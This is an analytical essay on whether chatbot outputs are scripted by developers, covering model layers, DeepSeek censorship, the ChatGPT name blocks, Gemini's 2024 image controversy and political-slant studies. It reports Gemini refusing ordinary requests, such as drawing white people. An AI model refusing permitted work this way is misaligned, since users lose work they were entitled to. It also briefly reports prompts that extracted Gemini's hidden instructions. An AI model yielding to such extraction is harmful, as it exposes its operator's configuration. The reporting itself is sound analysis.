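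OpenAI gives several reasons why its models depart from the Model Spec. Training may lag behind the Spec, which usually describes behavior up to three months ahead of the current models. Training may also accidentally teach something that contradicts the Spec, and it can't cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new situation.

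The Model Spec is therefore better evidence for the intent claim than for the cause claim. If ChatGPT lectures somebody about the ethics of tobacco, it is making a mistake that OpenAI has already described in a published example. The evidence is incomplete because OpenAI chooses what to publish and acknowledges that the Model Spec leaves out some internal policy distinctions. As for control, an editor can change a sentence in the document in minutes, but the model's answers stay the same until further training changes them.

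### What the company adds around the model

The system prompt is also written in plain language, but it takes effect immediately because it is part of the text from which the model calculates its scores. An employee can add a sentence and change the answers that millions of people get the same day, as xAI did with Grok in 2025. The employee chooses the exact wording but can't fully control its effect, because the model applies it to conversations the employee never imagined. A system message can also be used to compromise objectivity on purpose, which OpenAI has promised never to do in ChatGPT.

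When a chatbot searches the web, it adds text from the pages it finds to its prompt. The company's programmers write the search software, but not those pages. The added text can correct what the model learned in training. Lin cites a test in which adding search results to the prompt improved GPT-4's factual accuracy by 32.6 to 49.0 percent, with no change to the model. The text can also bring in errors and slants from the pages. A company can block an unreliable site quickly and fairly precisely, but it doesn't control what other sites publish.

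Filters check the user's request, the model's answer or both. The simplest filters look for words or names on a list. For these, the claim that developers control the answers is almost true, because an engineer can delete one entry without changing the others. Other filters are trained models that estimate whether a text is, for example, violent or hateful. People choose the categories and the cut-off score but don't decide each case, and moving the cut-off changes many cases at once. Earlier audits cited in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) found that such systems were more likely to wrongly flag text about people's identities, which was presumably unintended.

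Product code is ordinary software that displays error messages, ends conversations and routes each request to a model. If a chatbot's window shows "Something went wrong", a person wrote that sentence, and a programmer can change it without affecting anything else.

It can be hard to tell from outside which of these layers a company has changed. Dai and colleagues regularly asked OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 social issues and related topics. Refusals were rare, between 1.2 and 3.9 percent depending on the model, but the rates changed without announcement. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began to refuse much more text about Israel, and in early September GPT-5 began to refuse text about medication abortion. The researchers note that both topics were in the news. They could detect the changes with their method, but not whether the cause was the weights, an instruction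 or a filter, or whether anyone at OpenAI wanted the new refusals.

### How each kind of answer arises

Every layer can cause a refusal. The pretraining text includes people declining things, post-training can make declining more likely, and a system prompt can contain an instruction to decline. A search tool may find nothing, a filter may block the request, and product code may stop the conversation. Refusals are therefore the best evidence for the scripting belief, but also the easiest to misread.

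A political slant usually has more diffuse causes. The pretraining text may cover one side more often or more favorably. Raters may prefer answers that fit their own views, and instructions or search results can push in either direction. For *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and measured how favorable the descriptions were. The results differed between models from different regions, between languages, and among American models. The difference between languages is easy to explain if a model learned from different writers in each language, but would be odd if somebody had chosen the slant as a single setting. A filter can add to a slant by removing only one side's topics, but it can't make the remaining answers more favorable to a politician unless it also rewrites them.

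Most factual errors are probable text that happens to be false, and fabricated citations are the clearest example. Citations have a regular form, so a model trained on thousands of them gives high probabilities to a plausible author, a plausible title and a newspaper that covers such stories. Each token fits the ones before it, but no step checks whether the reference exists. ChatGPT once falsely linked Jonathan Turley, an American law professor, to a sexual harassment scandal and cited a Washington Post article. TechSpot notes that neither the scandal nor the article existed. No one at OpenAI wrote that citation. In the American court case *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer's filing included fabricated citations of this kind, and Lin describes how courts then began to order lawyers to disclose their use of AI.

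Another false claim concerned Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. According to Fortune (2023), ChatGPT listed him among those found guilty in a bribery case, but his lawyers say he reported the bribes. This probably happened because Hood's name and the bribery appeared together in the training text and the model got the relation between them backwards.

Other layers can also cause errors. A search result may be wrong, a system prompt may contain an outdated fact, and post-training may reward a confident guess over "I don't know". Sometimes an error looks like a political restriction. Pan and Xu asked Chinese models about Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, and one model described him as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons technology. They count this as a possible sign of censorship because it hides the correct answer. But presumably no censor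 wrote that description, and it is more likely that the training data contained too little about Liu, perhaps because censors had removed it, so the model generated a plausible answer instead.

### The names that stopped ChatGPT

Hood and Turley were later on a short list of people whom ChatGPT couldn't mention. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT refused to respond and ended the chat if the name "David Mayer" appeared anywhere in the prompt, according to 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*. The names of Turley and Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, had the same effect. Other users reported the same for Hood, Guido Scorza and the television journalist David Faber.

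Willison (2024), in *3rd December 2024*, notes that the problem affected only the consumer apps. Programmers who used OpenAI's models through its API, which lets other software connect to them directly, could still get the names. The cause was therefore something OpenAI had put around the model for ChatGPT, not the model's weights.

OpenAI confirmed this in general terms. It told reporters that a tool had mistakenly flagged the name for privacy protection, according to *Why wouldn't ChatGPT say this dead professor's name?*, a New York Times report carried by Deccan Herald. Within days ChatGPT could produce "David Mayer" again, but the other names still made it fail. The company wouldn't discuss individual cases. A theater professor named David Mayer had been confused for years with a Chechen rebel who had used his name as an alias, but OpenAI didn't say whether this was related to the block.

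The cause claim is true for this refusal, because someone built a tool that stopped the answer, even if no employee typed in the name. The intent claim is false for Mayer, if OpenAI's account is right. It is probably true for Hood, who had taken legal action over the false bribery claim, and less clear for Zittrain, who hadn't asked OpenAI to exclude him. The control claim is about as true here as it ever is, since OpenAI unblocked one name and left the others blocked. But the tool was crude, because blocking a name affects everyone who has it.

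The reporters also asked ChatGPT why it had been unable to say the name. It replied that it wasn't sure what had happened and could normally mention any name. One would expect that reply if the filter was outside the model, because the model would have no record of it.

In its 2024 description of its technology, OpenAI says it also post-trains its models to reject requests for private or sensitive information. So two refusals meant to protect privacy can come from different layers, one from a match with a name and the other from a learned judgment about the request.

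### DeepSeek's filter and DeepSeek's model

DeepSeek's political censorship is partly in its filters and partly in R1's weights, and tests of the app and the downloadable model help distinguish the two. When R1 became popular in January 2025, Meyer (2025), in *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot*, asked the app about Tiananmen Square. The app typed out information about the massacre, then deleted it and displayed a message written by a person, "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else."

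Meyer then ran a smaller version on a laptop, without DeepSeek's servers, and it answered the question. The laptop version was a different model, which DeepSeek had made by distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's answers), so this result doesn't show that all the censorship was in the app. Naseh and colleagues tested six of these distilled models on 10,030 questions that R1 censors, and each censored 0.3 percent or less. The full R1, however, keeps its censorship when people download it and run it themselves.

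R1's censored answers also look different from the message in the app. In 97 percent of cases, R1 skipped its usual written reasoning and produced a patriotic statement, such as that Taiwan has been "an inalienable part of China's sacred territory since ancient times". The other 3 percent were open refusals. A separate test with 30 new questions in each of 96 categories gave similar results, and in 66 categories every question was censored. GPT-4.1 had just generated these questions for the test, so nobody could have prepared replies to them, and R1 had evidently learned a general pattern.

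R1 probably learned much of this censorship in its later training. In the same study, DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, censored only 13 percent of the 10,030 questions. The difference is somewhat exaggerated, though, because the researchers had kept only questions that R1 censored, so any other model would appear less censored on them.

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, tried to separate the layers through DeepSeek's API. They asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics that the authorities had censored elsewhere. For 12 topics, or 1.9 percent, they received only an error message ("Content Exists Risk") or a blank. For another 72, about 11 percent, R1's reasoning was on topic, but the final answer contained none of the words in the question. Neither happened with 20 harmless topics.

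The error messages clearly come from a filter. The model seems to have learned the 72 evasive answers, but this is less certain. DeepSeek hasn't explained whether any software intervenes between the reasoning and the answer, and an answer may discuss a topic in other words. The results also don't fully agree with those of Naseh and colleagues, who found that R1's censored answers usually have no reasoning at all. The choice of questions may partly explain the difference.

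Chinese rules from 2023 require companies to prevent illegal content both by screening it and by retraining their models, so the law covers filters and model weights. Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in 100 separate conversations each. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36 percent of the time and BaiChuan, another Chinese model, 60 percent, while no model from outside China refused more than 3 percent.

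Pan and Xu conclude that Chinese companies probably restrict their models to comply with the rules, although they add that an observational study can't prove it. If the models refused only because they had learned from censored text, they should refuse far more in Chinese than in English. They did refuse more in Chinese, but that difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and foreign models. Chinese and foreign models also behaved much more alike on 30 less sensitive questions.

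Even if companies intend a restriction, they may not intend its exact boundary. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, gave ten models the same political requests set in China, a foreign country or an invented place. Chinese models refused more when the request concerned China. They also refused help with organizing people more often than help with expressing an opinion, even for peaceful gatherings in support of the government. And they refused some ordinary criticism that posed little risk of protest, although they could distinguish criticism from organizing when asked. A company has little reason to correct this if it fears a forbidden answer more than an unnecessary refusal. Liu and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of filters and weights either, but they also found the higher refusal rate for China in models with downloadable weights.

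Censorship also varies by language. NIST, the US standards agency, found that Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. When Naseh and colleagues translated their 10,030 questions, R1 censored nearly all of them in Chinese but only 61 percent in Farsi. A rule about topics would presumably apply in any language, so these uneven results are more typical of a model that learned from more training examples in some languages than in others.

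### One refusal with four possible causes

A chatbot asked to summarize a protest might reply, "Sorry, I can't discuss that topic." The user can't tell from the reply alone which layer produced it, but several observations can narrow it down.

- If a filter blocked the request, the same sentence comes back every time, usually at once and without any sign that the model began to answer. A small change in an irrelevant part of the question makes no difference to the wording.

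- If a filter removed the answer, the user may see part of a summary appear and then vanish, as in DeepSeek's app. This is the strongest single clue, because the text on the screen shows that the model didn't refuse.

- A refusal that comes from the system prompt tends to vary in wording, since the model composes it each time. It appears in the company's app, but not when a researcher runs the same model without the company's instructions.

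- A refusal learned in post-training also varies from run to run, and some runs may produce a summary instead. Unlike one caused by the system prompt, it remains when the model runs on its own.

Each of these clues can mislead. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) classifies a refusal as "canned" if the same exact text appears in a certain number of responses. That is a sensible way to count refusals, but identical wording doesn't prove that a filter produced them. A model can learn one refusal sentence from its training examples, as the Taiwan experiment showed, and a low temperature makes it repeat that sentence even more.

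Refusing every time doesn't prove that a filter is involved. If a model has a 95 percent chance of refusing a question, it will refuse in all of ten separate conversations about 60 percent of the time. With a 70 percent chance, that would happen only about 3 percent of the time. An observer can therefore infer from ten refusals in a row that the probability of refusal is high, but can learn more about the source from differences in their wording.

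Comparing the app with the bare model works only if both use the same model, which was the problem with Meyer's laptop test. An API isn't quite a bare model, since the provider may run filters there too, as DeepSeek did. People can't download the main versions of models such as ChatGPT's, and Lin calls the boundary between the weights and the filters in such models "empirically opaque". An ordinary user can often say only that one or the other probably produced a response.

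The table compares each layer with the three claims. Filters have two rows because a company can control a list of names much more exactly than a trained filter.

| Layer | Cause claim: a person wrote a rule or text that produced the answer | Intent claim: the developers wanted the answer | Control claim: they could change just this answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining data | Mostly false; people wrote the source texts for other purposes | Mostly false | False |
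| Post-training | Partly true; people write examples and ratings, and sometimes a stock sentence | Often true of the general behavior, uncertain for one answer | Mostly false; changes tend to spread |
| Specification or constitution | Partly true; a written rule may exist, but it acts through training | True if the answer fits the document | Mostly false; an edit has no effect before training |
| System prompt | True of the instruction, partly true of the answer | Usually true of the instruction, not always of its effect | Partly true; fast but inexact |
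| Search and other tools | Often true, but the writer is usually an outsider | Usually false for a particular result | Partly true; a company can block a source |
| Filter with a list of words or names | True | Usually true, except for mistaken matches | Nearly true |
| Filter that is a trained model | Partly true; people choose the categories and the cut-off | True of the category, not of every case | Partly true; moving the cut-off affects many cases |
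| Product code | True | Usually true, except for bugs | Nearly true |

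## Google Gemini's image generator, February 2024

The best-known evidence for the scripting belief is a set of pictures that Google's Gemini app made in February 2024, when people asked it to draw popes, Vikings, America's founding fathers and a German soldier of 1943. Many of the figures were Black, Asian or Native American, and some were women. Google had wanted its pictures to show a range of people and had probably added words to users' requests to get that range, so this case supports the belief better than most.

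### From launch to pause

Google added image generation to Gemini in early February. The chatbot sent a description to Imagen 2, a separate Google model that turned it into a picture. Google had once been wary of such tools. According to the Associated Press, the researchers who developed the first Imagen warned in 2022 about harassment, misinformation and bias, and Google didn't release a public demo. The release of ChatGPT then put Google under pressure to compete.

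The complaints began to spread rapidly on X on Wednesday 21 February. The Washington Post's *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024) describes a viral post in which the request "a portrait of a Founding Father of America" produced a Native American man in a headdress, a Black man, an Asian man and another dark-skinned man, all in colonial dress. The same account posted images of a Black woman as a Viking and an Indian woman as a pope. Other users posted images of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms.

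Some of these pictures were more wrong than others. The request for "an image of a pope" didn't specify a historical one, and The Washington Post pointed out that several of the cardinals who might have succeeded Pope Francis were Black, so a Black pope was plausible. But the Catholic Church doesn't allow women to become pope.

Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reports that, in repeated tests before the pause, Gemini declined to show a picture of a white person because the request "reinforces harmful stereotypes". When the testers asked why such a picture would be harmful, Gemini produced a bulleted list of reasons.

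Nobody measured how often any of this happened. The Associated Press couldn't verify which requests had produced the viral images. Gemini drew white people when a Washington Post reporter asked for a beautiful woman, a handsome man, an influencer, an engineer, a teacher and a gay couple. At The Verge, one reporter got Vikings and another got a refusal. People share the strangest pictures they get, so the viral images don't show what Gemini usually drew. Still, Google never disputed that the problem was real.

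Google first said that drawing a wide range of people was "generally a good thing" but that Gemini was "missing the mark here". On Thursday morning it paused all images of people. Popular Science's *Google pauses Gemini image tools after AI generates 'inaccuracies' in race* quotes the presumably scripted notice that Gemini then displayed, which began "We are working to improve Gemini's ability to generate images of people".

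### Google's explanation

Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, gave the official account on 23 February in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to avoid violent or sexual images and pictures of real people. Google had also tuned it to show a range of people, because its users live all over the world and someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity.

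By his account, two things then went wrong. The tuning meant to show a range of people failed to account for cases that clearly shouldn't show one, so Gemini overcompensated. Over time, the model also became "way more cautious than we intended", wrongly treating harmless requests as sensitive and refusing them. "This wasn't what we intended," Raghavan wrote. He said Google hadn't wanted Gemini to refuse to draw any group, and gave "a white veterinarian with a dog" as an example of a request it should fulfill.

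By the following Tuesday the complaints had spread to Gemini's text. When asked whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm, Gemini had answered that it was difficult to say. That evening Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, sent employees a memo, which Albergotti (2024) printed in full in *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'*. Pichai wrote that some responses had "offended our users and shown bias", but he didn't explain how the failure had happened. He promised structural changes, new product guidelines, a better launch process, and more testing, including red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail.

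### What the critics claimed

Many early complaints described Gemini's behavior without explaining it. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) quotes a former Google engineer who found it "embarrassingly hard" to get Gemini to acknowledge that white people exist. The engineer made none of the three claims in that remark.

Elon Musk, who owns X and founded the rival company xAI, wrote of Google's "insane racist, anti-civilizational programming", which is a cause claim and, because of the adjectives, also an intent claim. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made all three claims in one post. TechCentral, a South African news site, quotes him as writing that AI from big companies was "precisely executing" its creators' ideological agenda and that the bizarre output was "100% intended". The control claim is in the word "precisely", which rules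 out the possibility that developers asked for one thing and got another.

Conservative and anti-progressive outlets mostly argued about intent. Hot Air's *Former Google Insiders* (2024) said that Gemini "didn't malfunction at all". Quillette's *Google and the Gemini Debacle* (2024) denied that an unnoticed bug was the cause and called the result "deliberately engineered", though it also called it a "cock-up", which suggests that the engineers hadn't got what they wanted. The host of a technology law podcast distinguished more clearly between Google's intent and its control over the results. In notes that Lawfare published, he called the pictures "entirely deliberate efforts" by Google to give users what it thought they should want, but he blamed the bizarre results on "hubris and incompetence".

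The Daily Wire's *Just When You Think the Google Gemini AI Story Can't Get Any* also reflects an expectation of exact control. It compares Gemini to a calculator, saying that someone who enters two plus two wants the answer to that, "not five times 12". This is a reasonable demand to make of a product, but it is misleading as a description of how Gemini works, because a calculator gives a wrong answer only if it is faulty or sabotaged, while an image generator can draw the wrong thing when it is neither.

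The conservative columnist Ross Douthat was more tentative. In *Should We Fear the Woke A.I.?* (2024), he considered the possibility that Gemini was just "programmed for racial diversity", which is fairly close to what the evidence supports.

### The words added to users' requests

Google's published explanation doesn't mention added words. What people know about them comes from users, journalists and unnamed employees.

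The earliest report came about two weeks before the scandal. According to McKay's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images*, the AI specialist Peter Gostev posted a prompt on LinkedIn that got Gemini to reveal its instructions for generating images. Gostev observed that Google explicitly added mentions of different ethnicities to a user's request. Ars Technica's *Google's hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) gives "South Asian" and "non-binary" as examples of the added terms, and mentions another user who had prompted Gemini to describe the system.

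A chatbot's description of its own instructions is weak evidence, since it can make them up. Gemini's slips are more convincing. Know Your Meme reproduces a request for a picture of the people who founded Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chip company. Gemini's reply declined the request but offered a description with "the diverse ethnicities and genders you mentioned", though the user had mentioned none. When a reporter at The Verge asked for a US senator from the 1800s, Gemini's reply described the senators as "diverse", and the pictures showed what appeared to be three women of color and an Asian American man. Some users also reported that when they ended a request with the words "with a sign that says", the hidden terms appeared on the sign in the picture.

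Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* (2024) also tested this idea by asking ImageFX, another Google tool that used Imagen 2, for people from medieval England. The pictures were historically accurate. The test was small and informal, but it suggests that the problem arose in what Gemini sent to the image model, not in the model itself.

Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's Ethical AI team, suggested two possible mechanisms to The Washington Post. Google might have been adding ethnic terms to requests, so that "portrait of a chef" became "portrait of a chef who is Indigenous". Or it might have been generating more pictures than it displayed, for example ten, and showing the top four after ranking those with darker skin higher. A user could then see four dark-skinned chefs even if the other six were white. But ranking can only promote pictures that the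 model has already generated, and Imagen 2 apparently depicted medieval English people accurately from unaltered requests, so added words explain the historical pictures much better.

The most detailed account is by Mike Solana, whose outlet Pirate Wires was openly hostile to Google's diversity policies. Solana, in *Google's Culture of Fear*, cites people close to the project, none of them named, and describes roughly these steps:

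1. Gemini recognizes that the user wants a picture and sends the request to a smaller language model that exists only to rewrite such requests.
2. The smaller model turns "show me an auto mechanic" into several requests, such as one for an Asian mechanic in overalls and one for an African American woman holding a wrench.
3. The image model checks these requests against safety rules, draws the pictures, checks them again and returns them.

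The smaller model had learned to do this from examples that another language model generated by following a several-page "preamble" on diversity.

If Solana's sources are right, the cause claim is true only indirectly. A person wrote the preamble, a model generated examples from it, and a second model trained on those examples produced the words "Native American auto mechanic". Nobody at Google needed to type "Indigenous founding father" for one to appear. If Google instead used a plain list of terms, as in Mitchell's first suggestion, an employee did write the words, and only their combination with this request was accidental. Both versions start with text that somebody wrote on purpose, so the cause claim holds for the historical pictures about as well as it does for a system prompt.

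Google didn't disclose which version is correct, what the instructions said or who approved them, and it declined to answer The Washington Post's questions. Raghavan's word "tuned" doesn't settle the matter, because it can mean more training or just an edit to the instructions. NPR interpreted it as fine-tuning, a form of training, in *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* (2024). Albergotti blamed fine-tuning in one sentence and "software guardrails" on top of the model in the next. The prompt rewriting wasn't much of a secret, however. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* advertised a podcast interview with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as covering why Gemini rewrites prompts to add diversity.

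### Whether Google wanted these pictures

Google wanted its image generator to depict a diverse range of people. After the complaints began, Jack Krawczyk, who led the Gemini product, wrote that Google designed the generator to reflect its global user base and would "continue to do this for open ended prompts". He conceded only that historical requests needed more nuance.

There is no good evidence that anyone intended Gemini to depict a Black Nazi or a female pope. The pictures embarrassed Google in front of people of every political view, and Albergotti concluded from his reporting that nobody had set out to produce them. A rule that OpenAI adopted in July 2022 shows how they could arise by accident. Its image generator, DALL-E, began to diversify pictures whenever a request described a person without specifying race or gender, as in "firefighter". The phrase "founding father" doesn't specify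 a race either, though American readers know that it implies one. A rule like OpenAI's would diversify the pictures for both requests unless someone had thought to make an exception.

But Google should have caught the problem, since a tester who typed in a dozen historical requests would have found it within minutes. Solana's sources say that the Gemini team had been warned about "overdiversification" before the launch. If that is true, Google knew that its product made such mistakes and released it anyway. That would be serious carelessness, perhaps made easier by a belief that too much diversity was the safer mistake, but it is not what Andreessen alleged.

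The refusals are harder to judge. Raghavan's phrase "over time" is puzzling because a finished model's weights don't change by themselves, and he didn't explain what had changed. Some of the refusals look like general caution. When the Associated Press tested Gemini on the day of his post, Gemini also declined to draw the Arab Spring, the George Floyd protests and Tiananmen Square, which don't share a political side. But critics reported that Gemini drew Black or Asian people on request and refused to draw white people. General caution wouldn't produce that difference, though examples or instructions that treated requests for white people as suspicious might. Even then, Google may not have intended outright refusals, but the only evidence for that is its own denial.

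### Six months to bring people back

Google switched off images of people within about a day of the first wave of complaints. Faus's *Google aims to relaunch Gemini AI image tool in a few weeks* reports that on 26 February Hassabis hoped to have the feature back in the "next couple of weeks, few weeks". Axios reported that Google was resuming the feature six months later, on 28 August, in *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024).

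Google announced in *New in Gemini* that the ability to generate images of people would return with a new model, Imagen 3, at first only for paying subscribers writing in English. Google mentioned technical improvements, better test sets, red-teaming and "clear product principles", but did not say what had caused the old errors or how it had removed them. It also warned that not every image would be perfect.

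These dates count against the control claim, though less than they seem to. If the added words were the problem, Google could have deleted them in an afternoon, and the ImageFX test suggests that pictures of medieval England would then have been accurate. But the pictures would also have reflected the biases in the model's training data again. Google wanted the same system to produce a range of dog walkers and an accurate founding father, so the system had to determine from each request whether a range made sense. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the problem was "solvable but it will be a lot of work".

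Google probably delayed partly because it had a new image model on the way and, after such a public failure, good reason to wait. So the repair itself took at most six months. Gemini's text answers seemed to change much faster. Within a week, NPR found that Gemini now answered the question about Stalin by describing his responsibility for millions of deaths. Google may have corrected that one answer, or Gemini may have answered differently on another try.

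Tests of OpenAI's DALL-E 3 suggest that written instructions about diversity work unevenly even after years of adjustment. OpenAI's instruction had too little effect on some requests, whereas Google's had too much. Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, tested DALL-E 3 that March and April, when users could still read the rewritten requests. "A group of rich people" became "a diverse group of elegantly dressed people", yet slightly fewer than half of the 20 resulting pictures had any diversity of skin tone. The request "rich people" alone typically got no such addition. For "a successful person", all 20 pictures showed someone who appeared to be a young white man.

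### Ideology, haste or overcorrection

Many critics cared less about how the image generator worked than about Google itself. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Shaun Maguire, who worked at Google's venture capital arm until 2019, called the pictures a "symptom of a larger cultural phenomenon". The Free Press interviewed him and other former employees, who described pressure to favor minority candidates in hiring. Solana's sources gave similar accounts, and one person close to the project estimated that "half of our engineering hours" went into diversity.

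That testimony makes it plausible that few people at Google would have felt free to object. A former employee argues in The American Mind's *Are we ready to live in our new digital environment?* that somebody among more than 100,000 staff must have noticed the problem before the launch, and asks why Google's culture rewards silence. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, had accused Google of timidity, which would also keep employees quiet, even if none of them were zealots. But most of the evidence is about hiring and promotion, and some of the witnesses had left years before Gemini existed. Solana himself couldn't find one person responsible for the failure, and his description of a company where "nobody's in charge" is hard to reconcile with a precisely executed agenda.

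An explanation based only on Google's culture must also account for similar practices at other companies. OpenAI inserted similar terms in 2022, with some awkward results. Ars Technica noticed the same technique in Meta's image generator in December 2023, and Baum and Villasenor mention that Meta's tool also drew criticism for depicting racially diverse founding fathers. Either the companies shared an ideology, as some critics believe, or they shared a technical problem.

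Image models learn from pictures on the web, and without correction they tend to draw the most common association. When DALL-E 2 appeared in 2022, it usually drew chief executives as white men. A Washington Post investigation found that another model, Stable Diffusion XL, showed only non-white people receiving social services, although 63 percent of American food stamp recipients were white. Adding words to a request is much cheaper than collecting better training pictures, so companies used it as a patch. Hassabis admitted that Google had applied its version "too bluntly", according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google DeepMind CEO pledges Gemini will be back 'in a few weeks'* (2024).

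Haste would explain why nobody refined the patch before the launch. Willner thought that the people doing this work at Google probably lacked the resources to do it correctly in the time available, and Pichai's promise of better launch processes and testing is close to an admission of this. Overcorrection of an earlier bias is the best-supported explanation of the pictures, because it also explains the same mistake at Meta. Google's culture may explain why its version was so extreme and why warnings, if there were any, had no effect.

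### A stock example

People who think that chatbots hold the views their makers give them now often cite the episode. The libertarian magazine Reason called the episode an "unwelcome harbinger" in an article arguing that AI tools can't be neutral, because people train them and set their rules. The July 2025 US executive order on "woke AI" used the altered depictions of popes, founding fathers and Vikings as an example without naming Google.

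People retelling the story have tended to leave out the uncertainty about the mechanism. *Google Gemini Diverse Prompt Injection* (2026), an entry on a website about memes, states as fact that the pictures resulted from "hidden diversity instructions". That is probably correct, though Google's own account never mentioned such instructions. It is a larger leap to infer from the pictures that developers also scripted the chatbot's opinions. Words added to a prompt can put an Indigenous man in a picture of the founding fathers even if nobody gave the chatbot a view about them, and a political slant in its text may have quite different causes.

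People reach the same conclusion about other products without mentioning Gemini. On Adobe's support forum, Jonas36332540k23q (2026), in *I can't get white people*, complained that every image showed Indian people, even after asking for a young white couple, and called it "creepy and intentional". Another user replied that it helped to write "Caucasian" instead of "white". If the company had been deliberately excluding white couples, it would probably have blocked that word too.

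## Political slant: written in or learned

Political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) ran the largest study of how Americans see chatbots' politics. They put 30 political questions to 24 language models from eight companies, then had 10,007 Americans compare pairs of answers, which produced 180,126 judgments. Most of the topics, such as the death penalty and school vouchers, were disputes about values that facts alone can't settle.

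People saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. Harrison reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (2025) that Republicans saw a left slant in models from all eight companies, and Democrats in models from seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times as strong as Google's, and xAI's came second. Hall writes in Free Systems' *AI’s Political Architecture* that when the team repeated the study with models released by late summer 2025, Grok ranked as the most left-leaning.

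These judgments are about the text of an answer, so they can't show how it arose. An Alibaba model's answer supported abolishing the death penalty because executions give people no second chance, and didn't mention victims' families. People rated the answer as left-leaning, and presumably would have done so whether an Alibaba employee had typed in the argument, raters had rewarded similar answers in post-training, or the model had learned it from essays on the web. Grok's position is also hard to explain as deliberate, since Elon Musk had repeatedly complained that his own chatbot was too "woke".

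Westwood and his coauthors also told the models to take a neutral stance. People then saw less slant, and Republicans became slightly more interested in using the models. Critics can fairly ask why a company hasn't reduced a slant that one instruction could reduce, but failing to reduce a slant is different from writing it in. The instruction may also produce unwanted neutrality on other topics. Hall recalls that in February 2024 Gemini wouldn't say whether Hitler or Musk's tweets had done more harm to society.

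### Chatbots built to be conservative

The Washington Post tested six models in June 2026 with questions from the same study. According to Schaul (2026), *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, each model had to answer in 30 words or fewer, and a reporter then checked whether the answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. The Post repeated each question five times and found the results fairly stable. The shares below come from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, and the descriptions come from Schaul's article.

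| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments | How the company or its owner describes the product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 80% | "objective by default" |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | No reply to the Post |
| Gab's Arya | 50% | "built with Christian values and conservative principles" |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | Trained to "treat different political viewpoints equally" |
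| xAI's Grok 4.3 | 40% | "truth-seeking" |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | "balanced responses" |

Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones. The 30-word limit may have caused some answers to leave out one side of an argument, and Anthropic objected that Claude usually has more room for context. But Gemini included both sides in 93 percent of its answers, so the limit alone can't explain the one-sided answers.

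Arya is the hardest result to explain if a chatbot's politics are a setting. Gab, a right-wing social media site, has good reason to choose "conservative" if that option exists, and it advertises having done so. An earlier test suggests that Gab partly succeeded. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that Arya gave conservative answers to almost every question on two political quizzes. But when the researchers asked each question three times, Arya's answers differed for 42.5 percent of the questions, and it sometimes jumbled the words, producing "agreeStrongly" for "Strongly agree".

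The two tests may disagree about Arya because the testers accessed it differently. The Brookings researchers typed their questions into a chat window, whereas the Post connected through an API and supplied its own system prompt. If Gab relies heavily on written instructions to make Arya conservative, the Post's test may have left them out. Brookings attributes Arya's conservatism to fine-tuning, which would still have applied in the Post's test, but its researchers could observe only Arya's answers.

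Truth Search, the chatbot on Donald Trump's platform Truth Social, scored left on both quizzes even though it cited conservative outlets. Truth Social had apparently changed little besides the sources.

One of Grok's answers looks like the result of an intervention. In 2025, Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* noted that Grok often contradicted Musk on transgender issues. In the Post's test a year later, Grok gave only right-leaning arguments about trans rights, in line with Musk's public position. The Decoder infers that somebody deliberately changed the model's output on certain topics. This is plausible because xAI had done such things before, but a single answer is weak evidence.

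### Answers that depend on who asks

Most tests of political slant give a model a questionnaire without saying who is asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) examined whether models guess who is asking. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to adjust its answers to the user's views. In April 2026, they gave six models, none of them Grok, three sets of political questions and varied only how the asker introduced themselves.

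For the largest set, taken from Pew surveys, they compared each model's answer with those of real Democrats and Republicans by means of the Wasserstein distance. This measures how far a group's answers would have to move, on average, to match the model's. Suppose a question has four options, from "strongly favor" to "strongly oppose", and the model picks the second. If 40, 35, 15 and 10 percent of Democrats picked the four options in order, their distance from the model is

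(0.40 × 1 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.15 × 1 + 0.10 × 2) / 3 = 0.25

where 3 is the largest possible move. If the Republicans' answers are the mirror image, their distance is about 0.42, so the model's answer counts as closer to the Democrats'.

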